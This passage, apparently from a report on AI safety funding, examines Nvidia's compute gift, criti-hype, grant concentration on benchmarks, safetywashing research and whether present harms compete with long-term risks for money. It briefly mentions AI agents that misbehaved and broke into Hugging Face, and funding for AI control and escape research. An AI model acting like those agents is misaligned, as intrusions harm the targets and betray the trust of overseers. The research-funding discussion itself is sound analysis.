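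In the example at the start, compute made up $125,000 of the $375,000 cost of employing a researcher for a year. A group that got its compute free would pay $250,000 per researcher, the same as before the boom, and could employ 80 researchers with its $20 million. The saving would be smaller for groups that use little compute, such as those working on theory or law.

If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, $50 million would keep about 1,900 chips running all year. That is a lot of computing power for university groups, and the yearly amount exceeds the UK's entire Alignment Project. But it is about 0.007% of what the four large technology companies plan to spend on capital in 2026. The valuation of the gift is Nvidia's own, and the compute may cost Nvidia less to provide than researchers would pay for it.

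Nvidia has a commercial interest in the arrangement. Researchers will get the compute through its British cloud partners and develop their methods on its chips. In Nvidia's announcement, its chief executive Jensen Huang said that "AI capability and safety must advance together", a view that suits Nvidia because it sells chips for both. According to CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research*, the pledge came amid growing scrutiny of AI safety after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had misbehaved. Nvidia has good reason to fear that further incidents would lead governments to restrict its customers.

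Some recipients also do work that could make AI more capable. BOLD, a laboratory led by the University of Oxford, studies how AI systems can keep learning and adapting alongside people. SOFAIR, led by University College London, explores new open-source designs for AI. Nvidia says all of the compute will go to safety and security research, and most of it to the wider research community. But a method that lets a robot adapt safely to a new building may also make the robot more capable.

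In September, Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, promised a smaller sum, $5 million, for safety research. The money can cover researchers' hours and the use of commercial models. Both gifts fit the optimistic claim, because companies that profited from the boom are paying part of the costs it raised. Neither comes close to offsetting those costs for the whole field.

### Warnings that attract investors

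Safety warnings may also increase the spending on AI that safety research has to keep up with. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims and turns them into warnings. For example, a promoter says that his company will soon build a machine cleverer than any person, and a critic replies that the machine could kill everyone. An investor who hears both may put more money into the company, because both imply that it could soon own the most powerful technology in history.

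Belsunces Gonçalves suggests that this could be especially effective with AGI because hype makes investors feel that an opportunity is about to disappear, so they commit money before they can check the claims. If the danger is human extinction, a company can also present an extreme financial gamble as a moral duty by arguing that somebody careful has to build AGI before somebody careless does. He did not try to measure how much money the warnings attracted.

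AI companies' claims about AGI are hard to disprove because the companies largely choose what counts as AGI. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes their definitions as political instruments that help to justify their business models. One definition, in leaked documents about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, required OpenAI's systems to generate $100 billion in profits. An investor could eventually check that figure, but it would show only that the systems were profitable.

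The history of OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence that fear of AI can lead people to build more of it. Musk, Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015, partly because they feared what would happen if Google controlled advanced AI. Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million in 2017, which counted as safety funding. In 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the present AI boom. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. In November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion from investors, about 44 times the total safety grants expected that year.

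Without those fears, somebody else might have built similar products a little later. Google had invented much of the underlying technology, and Meta was also training large language models. Most later investors also had a simpler reason to buy, since Anthropic's revenue had risen thirteenfold in a year. The warnings plausibly helped create OpenAI and Anthropic, but there is much less evidence that they explain the hundreds of billions of dollars that followed.

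At a safety ratio of 0.25%, there is $1 of safety grants for every $400 of AI capital spending. A warning campaign that raises $10 million for safety would lower the ratio only if it also caused more than $4 billion of extra capital spending. An ordinary report or television interview is very unlikely to do that, but helping to found a leading AI company easily could.

This calculation counts every dollar of AI spending equally, but a donor might reasonably worry more about money that starts a new race than about money that pays for another data centre. On that view, founding OpenAI did more harm than its early budget would suggest.

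Many of the people who warn about superintelligence also ask for AI development to slow down, which they would be unlikely to do if, as Vinsel argues, their warnings served to advertise it. Jaan Tallinn funds work on speed limits and off-switches. The 2025 count of safety staff includes 20 people at Pause AI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in February that some experts at AI companies had quit in protest at the dangers of the technology, and a researcher who gives up a well-paid job to criticise a company is probably not trying to promote it.

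This is good evidence that such people are sincere, but a sincere warning can still attract investors. An investor or minister may believe that superintelligence is close and ignore the request to stop. People who ask for a pause can also start building AI themselves. In March 2023, Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. By July he had launched his own AI company, xAI.

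The months after the break-ins of July 2026 offer a rough test of whether alarming news brings in money, since the break-ins were frightening but also showed how capable AI agents were. In July the four large technology companies planned to spend $720 billion to $745 billion that year. In October the range was $720 billion to $740 billion, and Fitzgerald attributed the only cut to late deliveries. The news seems not to have raised or lowered their spending. But companies order chips and buildings long in advance, so any effect would be easier to see in their plans for 2027.

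## How the boom changes which safety questions are funded

Suppose a safety funder can pay for only one of two projects. A team of engineers wants to test whether the AI agents now on sale will leak a customer's data to an attacker, and expects results in six months. A mathematician wants to work out what it would mean for a machine much more capable than people to accept correction from them, and cannot say how long this will take or what a result would look like. The funder could choose the engineers without believing any hype, because their project is easier to judge and it will be clear soon if it fails.

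Hundreds of such choices can change a field. Students notice which groups are hiring and learn those groups' methods. A few years later, far more people can supervise and review experiments on current models than research on the mathematician's question, so her next application looks even riskier.

The boom probably strengthens funders' preference for research that produces quick, clear results. It supplies a stream of new models to test, and companies and governments want the results quickly. It also leaves grant-makers less time to evaluate how each dollar is spent. But funders in every science have this preference, so a concentration of grants on current models would not show that hype caused it.

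### Does AI research feed on its own benchmarks?

The loop Thais described, from test scores to investment and back, would confine AI research to scaling, meaning ever larger models and datasets. Some evidence supports each part of it. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI systems, can mislead because a model may do well by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions. Private investment in AI was 18 times higher in 2022 than in 2013, which gave companies good reason to exaggerate. The Chinese company Baidu cheated on the ImageNet contest while hoping to use its score in marketing.

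None of this measures the loop itself. That would require showing that higher scores brought in money, that the money went to scaling, and that other approaches would otherwise have received it. A simpler explanation is that scaling works. Among language models without chat training, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found a 96.5% correlation between rankings by general ability and by training compute. A researcher who bets on scaling after seeing this result may be responding to evidence.

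In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) measured whether the range of topics in AI research had narrowed. They took 1.84 million papers posted online up to August 2020, picked out those about AI, and used software to find more than 550 topics in the abstracts. They measured how evenly the papers were spread across topics and how different the topics were. On the measures that take account of each topic's share of papers, diversity rose strongly after 2012, when deep learning (the use of large neural networks) took off, and stagnated from 2017. Some of their checks showed a decline in the final years of the data.

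The timing only partly fits the loop, because the first five years of the deep learning boom made AI research more varied. The diversity measures are also relative. Klinger and colleagues acknowledged that a fast-growing field could explore more ideas every year while its diversity score stayed flat.

Their comparison of companies with universities supports Thais better. Papers with a company author covered a narrower range of topics and received about twice as many citations, 26.5 on average against 13.6. Companies did relatively more work on advertising, recommendation systems and chips, and less on health or on AI's legal and ethical effects. They also specialised in adversarial attacks, inputs designed to fool a model, which are a safety problem that also threatens products already on sale. The elite American universities that worked most closely with companies also studied a fairly narrow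 range of topics. Companies could therefore have influenced the rest of the field, but the study is descriptive and does not show that they did.

### Open Philanthropy's benchmark grants

The clearest sign of a similar concentration in safety funding comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, posted on the forum LessWrong in late 2024. The post covers the grants on Open Philanthropy's public list that were filed under risks from advanced AI, excluding policy grants. It sorts these technical safety grants into categories such as evaluations, interpretability and training new researchers, usually based on the grant's name alone.

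Open Philanthropy had listed $28 million of technical grants for the year so far, and 68% of that, about $19 million, was for evaluations and benchmarks. The author projected $10.8 million for all other technical grants over the full year, 83% less than in 2022. The author worried that the field would learn a lot about how dangerous systems emerge without doing much to prevent them. An Open Philanthropy grant-maker replied that evaluations can show people what models can do, and so persuade them to put more effort into safeguards.

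The 68% figure looks roughly right for this group of grants. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* put its technical team's spending on benchmarks for language-model agents at about $25 million. That is about 70% of the total when combined with the $10.8 million projected for other work.

However, the group was only a small part of the organisation's safety funding. The public list was incomplete, and much of the money for training researchers came from a separate programme. The $25 million for benchmarks was 15% of the organisation's $168 million of AI safety commitments for 2024.

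Most of the evaluation grants also came from a single call for proposals, so that year's figures may not reflect a lasting change. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said technical funding was low because the organisation had too few technical grant-makers and because, when it looked for opportunities it had missed, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. These reasons are an alternative to the hype explanation, though both could contribute. A small team can assess fifty benchmark proposals against one set of criteria much more easily than fifty unrelated theories.

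By the time of Open Philanthropy's report, the American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks. This suggests the grants paid for something useful, but also that donors were partly paying for tools that AI companies had commercial reasons to develop themselves.

### The large grants of 2025 and 2026

It is hard to trace how money has been divided among safety questions after 2024. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a survey of research programmes, was meant to show funders what others had already paid for and how much, but it says this "proves to be hard". Coefficient Giving's main AI fund publicly lists 264 grants for 2025 and the first ten months of 2026, according to Manifund, and the list omits some of the largest.

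The table groups some of the larger grants and programmes in Manifund's bulletin by what they mainly pay for, and includes one small theory fund for comparison. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Recipient or programme | Funder | Amount | Main type of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Coefficient Giving | 160 | Not stated |
| Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | over 70, for two years | Control of AI systems, mostly with current models |
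| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving | 25.6, for three years | Training and support for new people |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | Coefficient Giving | 10 | Possibly theory |
| Multi-agent safety call | Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others | up to 10 | How AI systems behave together |
| Mercor AI Safety Fund | Mercor | 5 | Mostly current models, including escapes and interpretability |
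| AI Forge, second round | DARPA and the NSF | about 1.5 per award | Interpretability, control and robustness |
| Corrigibility Research Fund | Lightcone Infrastructure | at least 0.2 | Theory of AI that accepts correction |

Of the amounts shown here, work on current models receives about seven times as much as theory, even if all of Tsimerman's institute counts as theory. But the grant to Resolution is larger than all the others combined, and Manifund does not say in its bulletin what kind of research the grant will fund. The true split could be very different, depending on what Resolution does.

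Benchmarks are less dominant in this list than they were in the technical grants of 2024. The larger awards pay for whole organisations, which can decide later what to study. This makes the money harder to classify but gives researchers more freedom to drop a fashionable question for a better one.

Training grants also affect which questions people study, even when they don't specify any. Coefficient Giving supports several mentorship programmes, including MATS, which trains more than 100 aspiring safety researchers a year. It says their graduates contribute to interpretability, evaluations and work on loss of control. A student who wants to work on interpretability can find a mentor, classmates and models to experiment on, but someone with an unusual theoretical idea may find none of these, even if the programme's rules allow it.

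### When a safety score mostly measures ability

A grant for "safety" can also pay for work that mainly makes models more capable. Ren and colleagues named this problem safetywashing and tested how easily it could happen by comparing models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general ability.

The researchers first gathered the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used a statistical method called principal component analysis to combine each model's results into a single capabilities score that captures as much of the difference between the models as possible. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings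 are identical, so the most capable model is also the safest. A negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 77.7% |
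| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, around half of the safety benchmarks measured much the same thing as tests of general ability. A company could raise its score on TruthfulQA by training a larger model and then call the result progress on safety.

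The way a score is calculated can create the problem. The Brier score is a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model is 90% confident in every answer and gets 90% right, while another is 60% confident and gets 60% right. Confidence matches accuracy exactly in both cases. But the Brier score adds a term for uncertainty, which is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first model and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the first model scores better only because it gets more answers right. Among chat models, Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure without the extra term.

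Research that uses a benchmark can still be useful when the correlation is high. A researcher can keep the model fixed, change only the safety method, and see whether the score improves. Ren and colleagues accept that this would help but point out that later researchers often ignore such rules once a benchmark becomes popular.

They also suggest that some researchers describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grant-makers. This is plausible, since safety funders are giving away much more than before. However, they did not examine any grants, so they show that the opportunity exists but not how much safety funding goes to capability work.

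Later studies make safety scores look even less dependable, for different reasons. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently, perhaps because their designers defined the concept differently. Rankings on one common test of bias, BBQ-accuracy, agreed more with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. Ren and colleagues had found much the same for one version of that test. The test is often the only one for bias that companies report when they release a model.

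Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined benchmarks for AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what agents did and say which were unsafe. Its main score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them and is right 52.7% of the time, which gives

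F1 = (2 × 0.527) ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Five of the 21 models tested scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent.

The link with general ability also depended on how Wang and colleagues scored the answers. Performance on safe and unsafe records together correlated at 0.71 with a test of general knowledge, but the ability to recognise safe records correlated at only 0.16. The second correlation had been 0.85 when they tested only nine models. Ren and colleagues used more than nine models, but a funder should still be slow to reject a line of research because of one correlation.

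### Who judges the research when the field grows

Some alignment researchers think that very large budgets, especially public ones, would make mislabelled and useless work much more common. A minister in charge of a large alignment fund would have to rely on experts to judge the research. If the money had attracted thousands of people, most of those experts would be typical members of the field, and they would favour the kind of work they do themselves. Newcomers would learn from them, and people with better ideas would struggle to find one another or win grants.

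Psychology is a common example. Its best researchers could recognise weak statistics, but the typical researcher could not, and the field filled with results that others failed to reproduce. Cancer research has also produced a lot of poor work, but clinical trials eventually show which treatments help patients. Nobody can run a trial on a superintelligence that does not exist yet, so useless alignment research could survive much longer. Some people who hold this view would prefer no public funding at all.

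Their critics reply that universities already support much specialised, long-term research that politicians do not understand. France funds unusually many permanent posts in mathematics and has won about a fifth of all Fields Medals, nearly as many as the United States. The critics also doubt that private funders do much better, since grant-makers in AI safety often rely on superficial signs of quality too.

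Mathematics is a convenient example for the critics because other mathematicians can check a proof. The mathematics in an alignment paper can be correct but have nothing to do with how real AI systems behave, and checking the equations will not reveal this. The comparison with mathematics works better for interpretability and other experimental research, where a wrong idea is more likely to produce a failed prediction.

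Neither side has measured how broad funding affects the quality of alignment research. The danger seems to come more from the size of the budget and the difficulty of judging the work than from the source of the money. An Anthropic employee who has millions to give and has never assessed a research proposal is in much the same position as the minister. The British Alignment Project's grant to Yoshua Bengio's LawZero also shows that a government institute can fund unusual work. But the institute employs specialists, and the project's £27 million is far smaller than the budgets that worry the pessimists.

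### Long-term work on current models

Concentrating on current models may be sensible. If the systems that could one day escape human control develop from today's language models, experiments on today's models are long-term safety research. The events of 2026 support this. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were built on language models, and Anthropic learned something about how such behaviour arises by training a model on flawed tasks. In 2014 nobody had a comparable system to study, so researchers had to rely much more on argument.

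Ren and colleagues go further and call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for machine learning research. They think long chains of verbal argument are a poor way to predict how real models behave. For example, people had argued both that more capable models would naturally resist deliberate attacks and that they would not. It depended on the attack. Performance on an older set of trick questions had an 81.5% correlation with general ability, but resistance to jailbreaks did not improve with ability at all.

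Experiments may give no early evidence of the most dangerous problems. An AI system that behaved well until it was powerful enough to stop people from correcting it would pass every earlier test. If funders pay only for research that gives quick answers, nobody will be paid to prepare for that case.

Whether a project's problem will still exist in more capable models is a better test of its value to long-term safety than whether the project uses current models. Ren and colleagues recommend concentrating on faults that persist or get worse in larger models, rather than those that larger models are likely to lose anyway. A grant to reduce common factual errors and a grant to reduce sycophancy would both pay for experiments on chatbots. By this test, the first does little for long-term safety, while the second could do a lot, because more capable models were more sycophantic.

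Funders also have reason to pay for some theory, in case the experiments miss something important. Backpropagation, the method deep learning uses to adjust a neural network's connections and reduce its errors, achieved little for decades until computers became fast enough. Klinger and colleagues use such cases to argue for continuing research on less fashionable approaches. They admit that funders cannot easily tell which of these are promising and which are unpopular for good reason.

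Some new money went to theory in 2026. ILIAD funds research on the foundations of alignment, including by people outside universities, but does not publish the size of its grants. Coefficient Giving committed $10 million to an institute that the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. It is reasonable to guess that the institute will work on theory, but Manifund's bulletin does not describe its research. The grant is nearly as large as the $10.8 million projected for all of Open Philanthropy's technical grants outside evaluations in 2024, but it is only about 1% of what Coefficient Giving is likely to give to AI safety in 2026.

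The Corrigibility Research Fund is much smaller. It supports work on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off. Even Ren and colleagues mention corrigibility as an example of useful speculation about what could go wrong. By the end of September, the fund had paid $132,000 in its first round of grants and $75,000 in prizes for existing research. More than 100 people or groups applied for the grants, and eight received an average of $16,500 each. At $250,000 per researcher-year, the average grant pays for less than a month of work.

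## Whether present harms and long-term risks compete for money

Researchers who study the harm AI does today have long suspected that talk of superintelligence reduces their funding. Much of their work is checking systems already in use. For example, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania used a program to identify children at risk of mistreatment and choose families for investigation. As Thais recounts, the program ran for two years before anyone found that its accuracy had been overstated and that it made substantially more errors about Black families than about white ones. People can agree that this check should have been funded sooner, whatever they think about superintelligence.

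### Two growing pies

In 2018 Krakovna denied that work on present harms and work on long-term risks were taking money from each other. She compared their funding to "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She thought donors drawn to advanced AI were unlikely to pay for work that applied only to current systems. If she was right, their money would probably not have gone to projects such as auditing hiring software anyway. Some of these donors' money did go to present issues, since the Future of Life Institute's first grants included work on AI's economic and legal effects.

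She made a similar argument about people. Long-term safety was still so small in 2018 that it had taken hardly anyone from other fields. It also attracted different people, since someone who cares most about social justice will probably study biased algorithms, while someone who cares most about the distant future will probably study superintelligence. She thought the two fields could compete only for media attention, and she would have given essentially all of it to current AI.

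Her argument about money holds for donors who have already decided what to fund. It does not cover people who want to do something about AI but haven't decided what, which presumably describes many of Anthropic's newly rich staff. Her argument about people is also weaker than it was. The count of full-time safety staff nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, to about 1,100, and a field growing that fast could be hiring people who would otherwise have worked on present harms, though nobody seems to have counted them.

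### The case that long-term risk gets too much

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates how automated systems affect people's rights, takes the opposite view. In its position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argued that effective altruism and longtermism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions.

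Their evidence about money is thin. Their main figure is $336 million from Open Philanthropy for alignment research, which they took from McAleese's overview of safety funding. It must cover several years, because Open Philanthropy's largest recorded year up to 2023 was about $82 million. They also give no comparable figure for research on present harms, so readers cannot tell whether the alignment figure is outsized.

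Thais makes a similar complaint, which is weak for a different reason, because it compares money raised by companies with grants to non-profits. Investors buy shares in a company like Anthropic to make a profit, and very little of that money would otherwise have gone to a charity that audits facial recognition.

Loi and colleagues are more persuasive about how longtermist donors choose. Suppose that spending $1 million on long-term safety lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, the grant saves eight lives on average. If we also count 100 trillion people who might live in the future, it saves about 100,000. A check on faulty medical software that saves 500 lives does far more good than the grant by the first count, but only 1/200 as much by the second. A donor who counts future people this way will put preventing extinction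 first, however serious the present harm is. Loi and colleagues also object that the probability in such a calculation is a guess, and that the arithmetic makes it look like a measurement.

Even if all this is right, it doesn't show that present-harms research lost money. As Krakovna argued, a donor who would never have funded that research takes nothing from it by funding something else. The largest long-term funder, Coefficient Giving, also doesn't apply the calculation fully, since it spent about two-thirds of its money in 2025 on causes other than AI safety. If its AI budget grows at the expense of anything, those other causes seem most likely to lose money.

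A June 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price disagreed, arguing in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggested this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that could kill everyone. On this view, people who want to dismiss the danger carry the burden of proof.

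Price also answered the worry about guesswork, using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. Before then, nobody had run hundreds of launches to find out how often a shuttle fails, so whoever decided whether to launch had only rough expert judgement to rely on. NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the real rate was about 1 in 100.

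His principle is a good reason to take extinction seriously, but a foundation cannot use it to decide how much to spend on preventing extinction. Price accepted that time and money are limited and recommended that one community deal with both kinds of risk.

The editorial also suggested that talk of all-powerful machines helps technology companies by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. But Swoboda and colleagues (2025) name Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, alongside the researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell as people who hold that existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) distracts from current problems. Companies can benefit from either argument, so who benefits from an argument is a poor guide to whether it is true. They can call the danger speculative when facing a law on advanced models, or change the subject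 to superintelligence when facing a law on privacy.

### What crowding out would look like

One field can receive far more money than the other without taking any from it. Suppose each receives $10 million a year, and new donors then raise funding for long-term safety to $50 million. The share going to work on present harms falls from a half to a sixth, but the amount stays at $10 million. One field crowds out the other only if a funder chooses to support it instead of the other.

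| Resource | Crowding out | Not crowding out |
|---|---|---|
| Money | A foundation cuts its grants for audits of hiring software to pay for research on superintelligence | A donor who never funded such audits gives more to long-term safety |
| Officials' time | A ministry's AI team drops a privacy bill to prepare a summit on extinction | The ministry hires a second team for the summit |
| News coverage | An editor drops a story on biased software for one on extinction | The newspaper prints more AI stories of both kinds |
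| Researchers | A specialist in fairness moves to long-term safety | A mathematician who would never have studied fairness joins long-term safety |

When a new donor gives everything to long-term safety, it is harder to tell whether work on present harms loses money. No existing budget for that work shrinks, but she might otherwise have given to it, and only she could say whether she would have.

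### Who pays for present-harms research

On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations announced a joint effort on AI worth more than $200 million. *Philanthropies Launch $200 Million Initiative to Support Responsible Use and Innovation* (Cino and Perkins, 2023) lists them as Heising-Simons, Packard, Democracy Fund, Ford, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Open Society and Wallace Global Fund.

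The $200 million was not all new. The MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* describes the members as "already investing" that much in the effort's priorities. The Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* refers to "aligning" their grants. The announcement therefore mostly covered money that the foundations were already spending or had planned to spend, and it set no period for spending it.

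Humanity AI, which followed in October 2025, is a clearer commitment. Its ten foundations promised $500 million over five years, and at least six of them had joined the 2023 effort. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* promises "new investments" and lists the members' fields as the arts, work, democracy, education and security. Those fields would apparently allow a grant to help musicians, so present-harms research will get only part of the $100 million a year. The coalition has begun making grants, including $500,000 to Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and campaigners together.

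How these sums compare with long-term safety funding depends heavily on the year. In 2023 the three main long-term funders gave about $80 million. If the ten foundations spread their $200 million over two and a half years, the two fields received about the same from these donors that year. A complaint that present harms got little by comparison would have been doubtful then, but it is much easier to defend now. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments in August 2026 alone equalled three and a half years of Humanity AI's average spending. This comparison leaves out universities and public research agencies, which also pay for work on bias and privacy.

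The main funders hardly overlap. None of the ten foundations from 2023 is among the 13 long-term safety funders on Manifund's list, and neither are Doris Duke, Lumina and Mellon, which joined for Humanity AI. Some of them could be giving through Longview or Astralis, which combine money from multiple donors and don't name all of them. On the public record, though, the two pools of funding Krakovna described still looked mostly separate eight years later.

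There is also no public sign that any of these foundations moved money from present harms to long-term safety. The table shows what Ford and MacArthur, two of the largest present-harms funders, gave to three groups in the field before and during the year the risk of extinction from AI became front-page news. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and grant lengths are included where known.

| Recipient | Funder | 2021 | 2023 |
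|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | 0.57 (5 years) | 1.33 (3 years) |
| Algorithmic Justice League | MacArthur | – | 0.50 (2 years) |
| AI for the People | Ford | 0.30 | – |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | 0.20 (2 years) | 0.35 (2 years) |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | Ford | 1.00 (3 years) | 1.10 (2 years) |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | MacArthur | 1.00 (2 years) | – |
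| **Total** | | **3.07** | **3.28** |

Ford made both of its 2023 grants to the Algorithmic Justice League in August, after the burst of publicity that spring about extinction from AI. Its yearly support for the group roughly quadrupled, from $114,000 to $443,000. Two months later the group's founder, Joy Buolamwini, warned that putting hypothetical existential harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources". Her own group had not suffered from such a shift, but she was talking about the whole field.

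The totals for the two years are nearly the same, which rules out a sudden collapse at these three groups but not much more. MacArthur may have made its 2023 grants before the spring. Foundations also take months to approve a grant, so a change in priorities in mid-2023 might not show up until 2024 or later. Three groups are also a small sample.

AI hype may have brought money into present-harms research. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025), Humanity AI's members wanted to reduce the control over AI held by wealthy developers, who were fuelled by an "investing frenzy." These foundations were reacting to the same boom that was making long-term safety donors richer. Two of them, Ford and Omidyar Network, had also bought shares in Anthropic by 2024, and if they kept them, the company's listing has left them with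 more to give.

Present harms and long-term risks are most likely to compete for money from the new AI fortunes, where a single budget has to cover both. The OpenAI Foundation's programme on AI resilience funds work on biological threats and on how AI affects young people, so a larger grant for one leaves less for the other. Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, far more than it has so far publicly promised to outside research on superintelligence. If the two fields do compete for this money, long-term safety research could get the smaller share.

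### Officials' time

Legislators cannot expand their time the way a foundation can raise its budget. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, accepted that governments could in theory deal with both kinds of risk, but thought that limited attention and political capital would often force them to choose.

His main example was a set of voluntary promises that the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. They applied only to models more powerful than any then available, so they did little to hold the companies responsible for the reliability and economic effects of products they were already selling. When OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman testified to Congress that year, he proposed licences for future models and dismissed questions about privacy and copyright. Another example is the British summit at Bletchley Park, where three of the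 four roundtables on risk concerned dangers close to existential risk and the fourth covered everything to do with democracy, rights and fairness.

Other events that year do not fit the pattern. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced days before the summit, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more distant dangers, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. The summit's organisers said they had chosen their focus partly because other international bodies and national governments were already working on bias and misinformation. This division of work is sensible if those other bodies do their part.

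Money can also buy officials' time indirectly, by paying for their advisers. Loi and colleagues point out that an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. According to Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, many people who work on present harms see the long-term side as better organised, and better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. This one placement shows that a funder of long-term AI safety work had access to a senator, but not that a bill on discrimination failed because of it.

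### What extinction stories do to public concern

Over about ten weeks in the spring of 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful models, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction. If public attention were fixed, these warnings should have reduced interest in present harms.

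Google searches about present harms mostly rose instead. Searches for "AI ethics" were 1.0 standard deviation (a measure of how much the figure usually varies) higher after that spring than in the months between ChatGPT's release and that spring. Searches for algorithmic bias rose by 0.5 standard deviations, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5. Prominent critics of present harms also gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.

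But ChatGPT had made people curious about everything to do with AI, which could have hidden a loss of interest in present harms. A statistical model of search data from January 2022 onwards was designed to remove this effect. Of 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms or with weapons, ten showed no clear response to interest in existential risk. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and the linguist Emily Bender rose as that interest rose, while searches for copyright and AI ethics fell somewhat. The model assumes that no unmeasured event affected both kinds of search. This is unlikely to be true, because an event such as a televised hearing in Congress could send people looking for both on the same day.

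An experiment avoids that problem because the researchers decide who reads what. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in topic but not in writing style. In the first study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second, they rated how likely those harms were within ten years and how large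 their impact would be. In the third, they rated capability, likelihood and impact.

The table shows how much the answers of people who read about extinction differed from the control group's. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

| What participants judged | First study | Second study | Third study |
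|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (scale of 1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of catastrophe and, in the first study, of immediate harm. Only the fall of 0.42 in the second study supports the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05) and did not reappear in the larger third study. In every group of the third study, people also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

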